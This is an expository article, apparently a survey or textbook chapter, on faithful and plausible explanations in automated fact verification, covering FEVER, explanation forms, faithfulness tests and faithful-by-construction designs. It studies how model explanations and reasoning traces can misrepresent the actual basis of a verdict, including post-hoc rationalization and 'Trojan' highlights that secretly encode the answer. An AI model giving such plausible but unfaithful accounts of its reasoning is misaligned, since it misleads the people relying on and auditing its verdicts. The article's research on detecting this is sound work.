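# Faithful and plausible explanations in automated fact verification

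## Claims, evidence, verdicts and the forms an explanation takes

Automated fact verification uses software to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The claim is usually a single sentence. The evidence is text from a source that the system's builders trust, such as an encyclopedia or a collection of scientific papers. The system compares the two and returns a verdict. Many systems also return an explanation, or rationale, which gives the reasons for the verdict in a form that people can read.

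Research on automated fact verification began as an attempt to speed up manual fact-checking. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact check public statements by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or days, according to Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*. Journalists also explain their verdicts, because a label alone often fails to persuade readers. When software generates the explanation, the text can be fluent and convincing while misrepresenting how the software reached its verdict.

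### The verification pipeline

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, and they split verification into predicting a verdict and producing a justification. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) counts justification as a fourth step. According to *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), human fact-checkers work in much the same order, choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing up the result.

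Claim detection selects the statements to check. One criterion is whether the general public would want to know if a statement is true, which includes a statement about January's COVID-19 cases but excludes "water is wet". People disagree about what is important, so some researchers instead ask whether available evidence could show whether a statement is true, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today".

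Evidence retrieval then searches a source for text relevant to the claim, typically by finding likely documents and selecting sentences from them. Most systems assume the source is reliable, so Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because the system checks the claim only against the retrieved text. If the source is wrong, a system can correctly return "refuted" for a true claim.

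Verdict prediction takes the claim and the retrieved evidence and returns a label. Besides labels for supported and refuted claims, most schemes have a third for claims the evidence doesn't settle. Some schemes have more. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a fourth label, "conflicting evidence".

The explanation comes last in the diagram, but systems don't always produce it last. According to Guo and colleagues, good evidence helps the system reach the correct verdict, while a good explanation, or justification, accurately reflects the model's reasoning and is readable and plausible. An explanation can therefore be good even when the verdict is wrong. Listing the retrieved sentences is a weak explanation because it leaves out how the system used them.

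### What FEVER looks like

Much of the research uses FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of popular pages and wrote short claims from them. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing one thing with a similar or dissimilar one, or making them more specific or more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France".

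In a separate task, annotators who had not seen the original sentence gave each claim one of three labels. For supported and refuted claims they also marked the sentences that justified the label. Researchers call these sentences gold evidence, "gold" being the usual word for a human reference answer. Three of the paper's own examples show how the labels work:

- **Supported.** The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The gold evidence is a pair of sentences from two pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other describing that county as the most populous.
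- **Refuted.** "Schindler's List received no awards." One sentence, which records the film's seven Academy Awards, is enough.
- **Not enough information.** "Shakira is Canadian." Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, and the guidelines told annotators to leave their own world knowledge out of it.

Labels partly reflect convention, as the Shakira case shows. Other annotators with different instructions might well have marked the claim as refuted. Five people independently labelled a sample of claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like the riots claim, 16.82% of the claims require combining evidence from several sentences.

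FEVER's main score gives credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if the system also returns correct evidence. The 2018 baseline reached 50.91% accuracy on labels alone and 31.87% with the evidence requirement. Those scores are dated, but the gap between them still matters for explanations because it shows that a system can return the right label with the wrong sentences. Part of the gap came from incomplete annotation. Thorne and colleagues checked 961 of the system's errors by hand and found that in 21.85% of them it had retrieved evidence that the annotators had missed.

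### Classifiers, language models and fine-tuning

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Here the input is a claim with its evidence, and the output is usually a probability for each label, such as 0.9 for "refuted". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Nobody can tell the reasons for a verdict by reading the parameters directly.

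A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The kind behind today's chatbots writes by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), adding it to the text and repeating. Given a prompt containing the claim, the evidence and an instruction, it can return a verdict and write reasons for it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one task better or answers in a fixed format.

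*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) traces verdict prediction from hand-written rules through early neural networks and BERT (a language model that researchers fine-tune into a classifier) to large language models. A present-day system can be as simple as the basic set-up in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, which calls one model once, with the claim, its speaker and date, and a packet of passages in the prompt.

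The wording of that prompt can greatly affect the verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on scientific claims that were all false. With the same full studies as evidence, a more detailed prompt raised the share of claims the model labelled incorrect from 32.54% to 74.60%.

### One claim, four explanations

An invented case makes the forms of explanation easier to compare. The claim is: "The Tarnholt Bridge opened to traffic in 1932." The evidence has three sentences:

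1. Construction of the Tarnholt Bridge began in 1929.
2. The Tarnholt Bridge opened to traffic in May 1934.
3. About 9,000 vehicles cross the Tarnholt Bridge each day.

The correct verdict is "refuted" because of sentence 2. Without that sentence, the correct verdict would be "not enough information", because a bridge begun in 1929 could have opened in 1932.

| Form | What it looks like here | When the system makes it |
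|---|---|---|
| Extracted rationale | "opened to traffic in May 1934" | Before or after the verdict |
| Written justification | "The claim has the wrong year. The bridge opened in May 1934, not in 1932." | Before, with or after the verdict |
| Proof-like structure | The Tarnholt Bridge = The Tarnholt Bridge; opened to traffic = opened to traffic; in 1932 excludes in May 1934; therefore refuted | Before the verdict |
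| Reasoning trace | "The issue is the opening date. Sentence 1 only covers construction. Sentence 2 puts the opening in May 1934, two years after the date in the claim. So the evidence refutes it." | Before the verdict |

An extracted rationale consists of words or sentences copied from the evidence. Some systems choose the sentences first and predict the verdict from them. More often, a separate method runs after the prediction and scores the input word by word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the result as a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, in which $a_i$ is the estimated importance of the $i$-th token. These scores can be estimated by deleting or masking a token and measuring how much the output changes. But fact verification compares the claim with the evidence, and scores for single tokens don't show which words are being compared.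 For example, "1934" in the evidence matters only because the claim contains "1932". Other methods therefore score pairs of words or longer spans across the claim and the evidence.

A written justification is new text, which Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) call "abstractive" in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*. They call an explanation copied from the evidence "extractive". A written justification can state how the claim compares with the evidence, which a highlighted phrase cannot, but it can also include things that are not in the evidence.

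The proof-like structure in the table follows *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021). The system goes through the claim from left to right and pairs each span with a span of evidence. It gives each pair an operator from natural logic, a system of inference that works on ordinary sentences without translating them into formulas. Equivalence means that the two spans have the same meaning, and alternation means that they cannot both hold, as with "short story" and "novel", or 1932 and 1934. A fixed table of transitions then determines the verdict from the sequence of operators alone. For the bridge, two equivalences leave the running verdict at "supported" and the alternation moves it to "refuted".

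A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. It looks like a long written justification, but researchers introduced it to make answers more accurate, and its use as an explanation was a by-product.

Besides these four forms, Warren and colleagues also list counterfactual examples, which show a minimal change to the input that would alter the verdict, and case-based explanations, which point to similar claims that people have already labelled.

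### Before, with or after the verdict

Let $x$ stand for the claim and evidence together, $\hat{y}$ for the verdict and $z$ for the explanation. Sun sets out three orders, where $p(a \mid b)$ is the probability of $a$ given $b$ and $\sim$ means "drawn from":

- Predict, then explain: $\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, then $z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$
- Explain, then predict: $z \sim p(z \mid x)$, then $\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$
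- Both together: $(z, \hat{y}) \sim p(z, \hat{y} \mid x)$

When the prediction comes first, the formula for the verdict does not include $z$. The system returns "refuted" for the bridge before it generates the justification, so the justification cannot have contributed to the verdict. It may still describe accurately how the system reached the verdict, but nothing in the set-up ensures this. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of an additional text generator that learns from human explanations and runs after the decision has been made. This training favours convincing text and does not guarantee that the text describes the model accurately.

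When the explanation comes first, $z$ can influence the verdict, but it doesn't have to. The formula still includes the claim and evidence $x$, so the model may compute the verdict from $x$ without using $z$. Krishna and colleagues prevent this by computing the verdict from the proof alone, although researchers dispute whether even this is enough for faithfulness. A model that produces the explanation and verdict together still has to put one of them first if it writes from left to right.

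Studies differ on how often the text a model writes before its answer affects that answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and forced the model to answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The tasks were multiple-choice and numeric questions, search queries and choices between tools, so these figures may not apply to fact verification.

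*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could predict the final answer before the reasoning began, and that shifting the activations in the probe's direction changed the answer. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no such early signal in its set-up, where a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.178 against a chance level of 0.180.

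*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that training a small language model to reason before giving a verdict improved its accuracy in verification. A one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write its reasoning and then a yes-or-no verdict reached 78.1% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. The same model, fine-tuned on the same examples to give only the verdict, reached 57.5%. Prompting the original model to reason step by step, without fine-tuning, lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. But the fine-tuning comparison is between two differently trained models, and a higher average does not establish that any particular reasoning trace determined its verdict.

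Asking a model to explain its verdict can change that verdict, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so the model may reach a different one than it would have without the request.

### Plausible, faithful, grounded

Suppose a system returns "refuted" for the claim about the bridge and adds, "The claim has the wrong year. The bridge opened in May 1934, not in 1932."

**Plausibility** is how convincing people find an explanation, and this one would convince nearly anyone who could see the three sentences.

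**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its verdict. An explanation that cites evidence against a claim is unfaithful if the model returned "refuted" because the claim ended in a year and most such claims in its training data happened to be false.

**Grounding** means that the evidence supports the statements in the explanation. Sentence 2 supports this explanation, but it would not support the addition "after a strike delayed the work".

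The example is plausible and grounded regardless of how the model reached its verdict, so neither property shows that an explanation is faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the model relied on the year at the end of the claim, a faithful explanation would include that, and few readers would find it a good reason. Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean grounding, so a high faithfulness score in those papers may be no evidence about the model's process.

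### Who reads the explanations

Warren and colleagues name fact-checkers, content moderators, developers and laypeople as groups with different needs. A fact-checker deciding whether to rely on a verdict wants, among other things, references to specific evidence. A member of the public may want to dispute a verdict, and a developer needs to find out why the system went wrong. A plausible but unfaithful explanation of a faulty model is harmful to a developer because it hides the fault.

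Auditors and regulators are another audience for explanations. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (Augenstein, 2021) cites European Union rules that require explanations from models used in decision-making and require online platforms to report transparently.

Research papers seldom specify which of these readers their explanations are for. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, analysed the accounts that 100 highly cited papers gave of how people would use the technology. Of the accounts that involved producing justifications, only 6.25% mentioned who would use the output, and those users were always professional journalists.

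## Arguments about what makes an explanation plausible or faithful

In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg complained that most papers on explaining language software did not say whether they were evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and that some confused the two. To illustrate the harm, they described a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge wrongly takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a convincing one may be the worst kind because of the legal consequences.

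### The four combinations

Suppose two models return "refuted" for the claim that the Tarnholt Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. Model A compares the date in the claim with the date in the evidence. Model B returns "refuted" for any claim that ends in a year.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Model A: "The bridge opened in May 1934, not in 1932." | Model B: "The bridge opened in May 1934, not in 1932." |
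| **Implausible** | Model B: "The claim ends in a year, and claims that end in a year are usually false." | Model A: "About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day, so it did not open in 1932." |

Both explanations in the top row are grounded, and a person can check that without knowing which model wrote the text, so models A and B would get the same score. To tell the models apart, someone has to change the input and check whether the verdict changes. If the evidence gave the opening date as May 1932, model A would return "supported" and model B would still return "refuted".

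An explanation's faithfulness is not evidence that the verdict is right. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation of a scientific model describes the model, while the reason to believe the model's outputs is its record of accuracy.

Efforts to improve plausibility can reduce faithfulness. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made the edits smaller and closer to the words people would pick out, but also less faithful, meaning that they changed the model's decision less reliably.

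### Why human ratings don't measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

They rule out human reference answers for a similar reason. Annotators mark the evidence a model should have used, but an explanation method also has to work when the model is wrong. A faithful explanation of a bad decision may look nothing like the evidence they marked.

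An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses models that explain human choices, but one of the arguments also applies to fact verification. A predictor followed by a persuasive narrator can produce both accurate predictions and plausible reasons, so an evaluation has to include a test that such a pair would fail. The pair could be a classifier that returns the verdict and a language model that then writes a justification from the claim, the evidence and the label. It could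 do well on accuracy, reader ratings and grounding at once.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

The alternative is to test the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that gives different explanations for two models with identical behaviour therefore fails.
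- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A small edit that leaves the verdict alone should therefore leave the explanation alone too.
- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. This is the basis for deletion tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove the cited evidence or keep nothing else.

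At least two of these assumptions are doubtful in fact verification. Suppose every claim ending in a year in a test set is false, and no other claims are. One model could compare each claim with the evidence while another only checks whether the claim ends in a year, and both could return identical verdicts. The model assumption is therefore safe only if the models make the same predictions on every possible input, which nobody can check. The parts of the input are also not independent, because the task is to compare the claim with the evidence.

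*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper with no experiments, argues that all three assumptions fail for self-explanations, its term for a language model's explanations of its own outputs. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model can also ignore the text it is given and answer from what it learned in training, so deleting the sentence about May 1934 might leave the verdict at "refuted".

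This last objection is weaker than it looks. If the explanation attributes the verdict to the sentence, and the verdict stays the same without it, then the test has found a real mismatch, and the paper concedes that the result can be read this way. The paper's objection about unnatural text is harder to answer. Cutting words from a passage may make the model refuse to answer or behave in some other way that it would not on ordinary text, and the change in output is then weak evidence about the original verdict. The paper recommends repeating runs and measuring sensitivity to the prompt separately.

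### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that anyone who looks for a counter-example to a method's faithfulness will probably find one. Researchers had been publishing such counter-examples for one method after another, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered unproductive.

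They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, since it might be faithful enough for some and not for others. For instance, a method might be dependable on claims about dates but poor on claims that compare quantities. They leave how to measure this to other researchers.

Tests can give stronger evidence that a single explanation is unfaithful than that it is faithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that a "faithful" result can only be provisional, because the next edit to the input might expose an inconsistency. The paper also argues that tests which look only at outputs measure a model's self-consistency, whereas faithfulness depends on the model's internal processes.

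*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured faithfulness by degree. It had other models predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of those predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. The explanations therefore carried information about the models that a simple label of "unfaithful" would omit, although most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

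Measuring faithfulness on a scale also requires some idea of what a fully faithful explanation would be. Sun asks whether a language model has a single line of reasoning that an explanation could recover, or whether the computation is so spread out that any explanation captures only part of it. If it is spread out, a one-sentence justification could accurately describe one influence on the verdict but omit several others.

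### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Some systems are designed to avoid having to test whether an explanation is faithful. A selector picks out words or sentences, and a predictor makes the decision after reading only those. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) calls the selected text a faithful explanation because the predictor had no access to the rest.

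This shows which text the predictor could have used but, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, not why the system selected that text or how the predictor used it.

In fact verification the guarantee covers even less, because the predictor must also read the claim. (Two of the paper's five datasets have the same structure, with a query in place of the claim, and the system selects only from the accompanying text.) A predictor that worked like model B could ignore the selected evidence, and the system would still present "opened to traffic in May 1934" as its faithful explanation.

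The selector can also hide the reason for a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a review by someone disappointed that a film about the history of Iran was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also learned from human annotators, who would avoid giving that word as a reason. It can compute "negative" from "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", from which the predictor also gets "negative". The highlighted word is then the only one the predictor received, but the explanation omits the word that determined the outcome.

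A model that appears to select evidence and then predict a label may actually predict the label first, select evidence based on that prediction, and then predict again. Training the selector and predictor separately, as Jain and colleagues do, doesn't rule this out, because their selector uses importance scores from a model that has already learned to predict the label from the full text. The proofs in ProoFVer have a similar problem. The operators determine the verdict, but a neural network chooses the operators, and it could choose "alternation" because the claim ends in a year rather than because of the evidence.

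The selection of highlighted words can also encode the answer in a way no reader would notice, for example by falling near the start of the text for one label and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could happen, they trained a classifier to recover a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, the classifier reached 41.4% for an older system and 35.35% for the one by Jain and colleagues. On short film reviews with two labels, it reached 52.22% for Jain and colleagues' system, barely above chance. These results show that the design doesn't prevent the predictor from using the positions, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, they don't prove that it did.

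Their remedy is to have the model predict from the full text first, then select a passage, and then verify that the model makes the same prediction from the passage alone. The passage is no longer presented as everything the model used, only as enough evidence for the same decision. For fact verification, the model also needs to be run on the claim without any evidence. This would expose the problem with Model B, which returns "refuted" whatever evidence accompanies the claim and so would pass the first check with any passage.

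### Eight criteria for fact-checking explanations

The best-known list of desirable properties for fact-checking explanations does not include faithfulness. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) compares ten systems against eight properties, seven taken from a general list of requirements for explanations in machine learning and one, impartiality, from the literature on journalism. The counts below show how many of the ten systems addressed each property, regardless of how well.

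| Property | What the explanation should do | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Correct the claim or show which part is wrong | 0 |
| Causal | Draw on a full causal model linking inputs to predictions | 0 |
| Coherent | Agree with the user's prior knowledge, or at least with natural laws | 3 |
| Context-full | Give enough context for the user to understand it | 10 |
| Interactive | Let users give feedback to the system | 2 |
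| Impartial | Keep bias in the evidence from influencing it | 2 |
| Parsimonious | Leave out redundant text | 7 |
| Chronological | Take account of when someone made the claim and what information existed then | 0 |

The causal property comes closest to faithfulness, and no system had it. Coherence is closer to plausibility, which can conflict with faithfulness. For example, a faithful explanation of model B would conflict with what most readers know about how to check a date.

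Warren and colleagues object that the list reflects what developers intuitively find satisfactory rather than the needs of people who would use the explanations. The objection is fair, though the list also borrows from journalism. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals and found what they call "limited support" for the criteria. The fact-checkers gave some support to coherence, causality, context and impartiality. They also gave some support to parsimony, but wanted enough detail to repeat the work, even if that made explanations longer. Warren and colleagues therefore add that explanations must be replicable and verifiable and must explain uncertainty and gaps in the information.

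### Does fact-checking need faithfulness?

If readers can check an explanation against the evidence, it may not matter how the model reached its verdict. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations of AI advice are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the prediction, as opposed to spelling out the AI's reasoning. Fok adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification. The bridge claim is an exception, since a reader who looks up the sentence about May 1934 has good grounds for rejecting the claim, whether the justification came from model A or model B.

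Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, likewise treat explanations as reasons offered to people. They leave faithfulness to other work and ask what properties an explanation should have given its form, which can be free text, a chain of connected statements, or a set of arguments that support and attack one another. One of their examples is the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House. Two arguments against it are that the country is a republic with no king and that the White House is the president's official residence. A reader can assess both arguments without knowing anything about the model.

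The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed. Some wanted explanations they could easily pass on to readers, even if the tool didn't work that way, while one worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

The argument for faithfulness is that an unfaithful explanation can hide mistakes the model will make on other claims. Model B will return "refuted" for the true claim "The Tarnholt Bridge opened to traffic in 1934", and readers could not have predicted this from its justification for the earlier verdict. Atanasova (2022), in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, argues that explanations must be faithful to the model's reasons, partly because they can then uncover mistakes and unfairness in its decisions. Jain and colleagues give the example of a model that exploits a sensitive feature such as gender, which an unfaithful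 explanation would hide.

Shortcuts like model B's are a practical concern. Kotonya and Toni describe earlier work that built a rebalanced version of FEVER and showed that models could reach high accuracy by exploiting quirks of the original dataset. That work found the shortcuts by changing the test data, so faithful explanations are not the only way to find them. But a test set measures a model's overall behavior, and a fact-checker can't use it to determine whether a particular verdict came from a shortcut.

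Those who argue that checkable reasons are enough also assume that readers check them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites a study in which people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw none. Retrieved passages were the safer aid in that study. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. They argue that the user wants to understand the decision, and that a system built to persuade works against this, especially when the model is wrong.

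*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments rather than value them for revealing how the model reached its conclusion. But it also states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are consistent only if we distinguish between two ways of using a verdict. A fact-checker who reads the evidence and decides independently can use a good argument from any source. Someone who accepts the verdict without doing that work is relying on the model, so it matters whether the stated reasons are the ones that will determine its next verdict. Automation is meant to save fact-checkers time, so few of them will want to repeat every check.

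## Building models that decide only from selected evidence or a proof

Someone who accepts a verdict without repeating the check needs some assurance about what produced it. A system can provide this by basing its verdict only on the sentence or proof it shows the reader. Some systems enforce this restriction less strictly than others, which leaves the model ways to reach a verdict that the explanation doesn't show.

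### One sentence at a time

Earlier systems that selected evidence and then predicted from it often needed two separate models and training data in which people had marked the right evidence. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a single network to do both jobs using only the correct verdicts as labels. The network pairs the claim with each sentence in turn and predicts a verdict for each pair, plus one with no evidence, so it never processes a document as a whole.

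With $q$ for the claim and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the sentences, the candidates are

$$(q, \emptyset),\ (q, s_1),\ \dots,\ (q, s_n)$$

For candidate $i$ the network, a BERT model, outputs a list $z_i$ with one raw score per label. The highest score serves as its confidence, and a softmax turns the confidences into positive weights that add up to one:

$$c_i = \max(z_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

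Each candidate also has a loss $l_i$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows as the answer gets worse. Training minimises the weighted sum

$$L = \sum_i w_i\, l_i$$

Without the softmax, the network could push $L$ towards minus infinity by making every confidence hugely negative, and it would learn nothing. The softmax makes the weights add up to one, so $L$ is lowest when the weight goes to the sentence that best predicts the label. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread, and a low value concentrates them on one sentence sooner.

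Here is one training step for the claim that the Tarnholt Bridge opened to traffic in 1932, with invented scores and $\tau = 1$. The correct label is "refuted".

| Candidate | Score for "supported" | Score for "refuted" | Confidence $c_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Loss $l_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1. Construction began in 1929 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
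| 2. Opened in May 1934 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 3. About 9,000 vehicles a day | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The weighted sum is about 0.21, and nearly half of it comes from sentence 1, where the network favors the wrong verdict. With the losses fixed, the slope of $L$ with respect to $c_i$ is $w_i(l_i - L)/\tau$. Training therefore raises the confidence of sentence 2, the only candidate whose loss is below 0.21, and lowers the others.

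To make a prediction, the network takes the candidate with the highest weight and returns the label that scores highest for that candidate:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_i w_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max z_{\hat{r}}$$

In the bridge example, the model selects sentence 2 and the verdict "refuted". Rewriting sentence 3 could change the verdict only if it led the model to select sentence 3 instead. The verdict is therefore guaranteed to come from the selected sentence, but as Glockner and colleagues point out, this doesn't show which words in that sentence mattered.

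They tested the method on the version of FEVER in ERASER, a benchmark of texts with human-marked evidence. This version supplies a relevant document for each claim and omits the "not enough information" label, leaving two labels. Rationale F1 combines precision and recall against the marked sentences. In the last column, a prediction counts only if both the label and the evidence are right.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rationale F1 | Label and evidence both right (%) |
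|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the whole document | 90.2 | – | – |
| Two-model pipeline, trained on marked evidence | 87.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| One sentence, trained on verdicts only | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| One sentence, trained on marked evidence too | 90.7 | 91.9 | 83.9 |

So deciding from a single sentence barely reduced accuracy. But for about 18% of claims, the model trained only on verdicts got the label right without selecting a full set of the evidence annotators had marked. Some of the sentences it selected may be good evidence that the annotators missed, and in other cases the model may have guessed from the claim. A correct label is thus often available without the evidence a person would choose. These cases don't make the explanations unfaithful, since the model did decide from the claim and the sentence it displayed. Training on marked evidence raised rationale F1 by 12 points but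 accuracy by only 0.6, so it mostly changed which sentence the reader sees.

The method also can't stop the network from using the claim's wording. A model that returns "refuted" for any claim ending in a year would give all four candidates in the table a high score for "refuted", and tiny differences in score would decide which sentence it displayed. Glockner and colleagues found signs of something similar in the model trained on verdicts alone. A fair number of rejected sentences scored close to the maximum, which suggests that the selected sentence was not essential. They also used Symmetric FEVER, a test set that adds new claims and evidence so that a claim's wording no longer predicts its label. BERT's F1 score on this set was 64.5, while the one-sentence model scored 65.1 without marked evidence and 67.8 with it. All three had scored about 90 on ordinary FEVER, so forcing the model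 to pick a sentence did little to make it rely on that sentence.

FEVER also suits the method unusually well. Of the 97,957 training claims, 96,702 need only one sentence of evidence, and each document has evidence for only one side. On film reviews, which tend to mix praise and criticism, accuracy without marked evidence fell to 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for BERT. Evidence on political claims can be just as mixed, so I expect the method to have similar trouble with them.

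Cutting a document into sentences also loses context. A reader who sees only "It opened in May 1934" can't tell what opened. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing readers the selected sentence with the text around it.

### Rewarding good explanations during training

Another approach is to let the model process the whole document and reward it when its explanations pass a test. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, trained a model to predict the label and score every sentence at the same time. During training, the program samples a set of cited sentences according to those scores and runs the model twice more, once on the cited sentences alone and once on the others. The reward is

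$$R = N_{\text{cited}} - N_{\text{rest}} - |p - \lambda|$$

where $N_{\text{cited}}$ counts the cases in which the cited sentences alone give the original label, $N_{\text{rest}}$ counts those in which the other sentences give it, $p$ is the share of sentences cited and $\lambda$ is a target for that share. If the model cites sentence 2 for the bridge, it gains a point when sentence 2 alone still yields "refuted" and loses one when sentences 1 and 3 also do. A model that only checks whether the claim ends in a year gains nothing overall.

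One further term penalises the model if its sentence scores change when a few random words are masked. Another penalises it if its confidence in the label can't be estimated from the sentence scores.

The reward substantially improved only one of the two properties it measured. On FEVER, the share of cases in which the cited sentences alone preserved the label rose from 85.1% to 97.4%. But the other sentences also preserved it in 83.6% of cases, barely down from 85.1%. Some of this has harmless explanations. A document can contain several sufficient sentences, and with only two labels, a model without its evidence will sometimes pick the same one. A more worrying explanation is that the model relies on the claim's wording. Given only the claim, the model trained without the reward still reached 75.7% accuracy, against 89.4% with the document. The reward lowered the claim-only figure to 73.9%.

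In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Without the reward, the model cited a sentence giving the actress's date of birth and profession, but with it, the model cited the sentence that names the role. Both versions returned "refuted" with a probability of 0.99, so a reader could not tell from the verdict that the first version's explanation was useless.

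This design also guarantees less than the one-sentence model, because information from an uncited sentence can still affect the verdict. The network encodes all the sentences together and computes its label scores from the full input, then multiplies those scores by the sentence scores.

When Atanasova and colleagues trained the model without human-marked evidence, rationale F1 on FEVER dropped from 93.9 to 56.1, and adding the reward lowered it to 51.6. They conclude that models need human-marked evidence to learn to predict for the right reasons. This conclusion is reasonable if the aim is a model that reasons as people do, but agreement with people doesn't measure faithfulness.

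### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

Checking a multi-hop claim requires combining evidence from more than one sentence. For example, to check that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county, a model needs one sentence about where the riots happened and another about that county's population. A selector that scores sentences one by one may discard the second because it doesn't mention the riots.

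Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022), in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, tackled this with a system named SaGP. It treats each piece of evidence, paired with the claim, as a node in a graph and connects every node to every other. A neural network passes information along the connections, so the node for one sentence can pick up what it needs from another. SaGP then learns which connections to weaken and which nodes to keep. Its main training signal is the cross-entropy between the verdict from the kept nodes and the verdict from the full graph:

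$$L_{\text{fidelity}} = \text{CrossEntropy}(\hat{y}_{\text{kept}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{full}})$$

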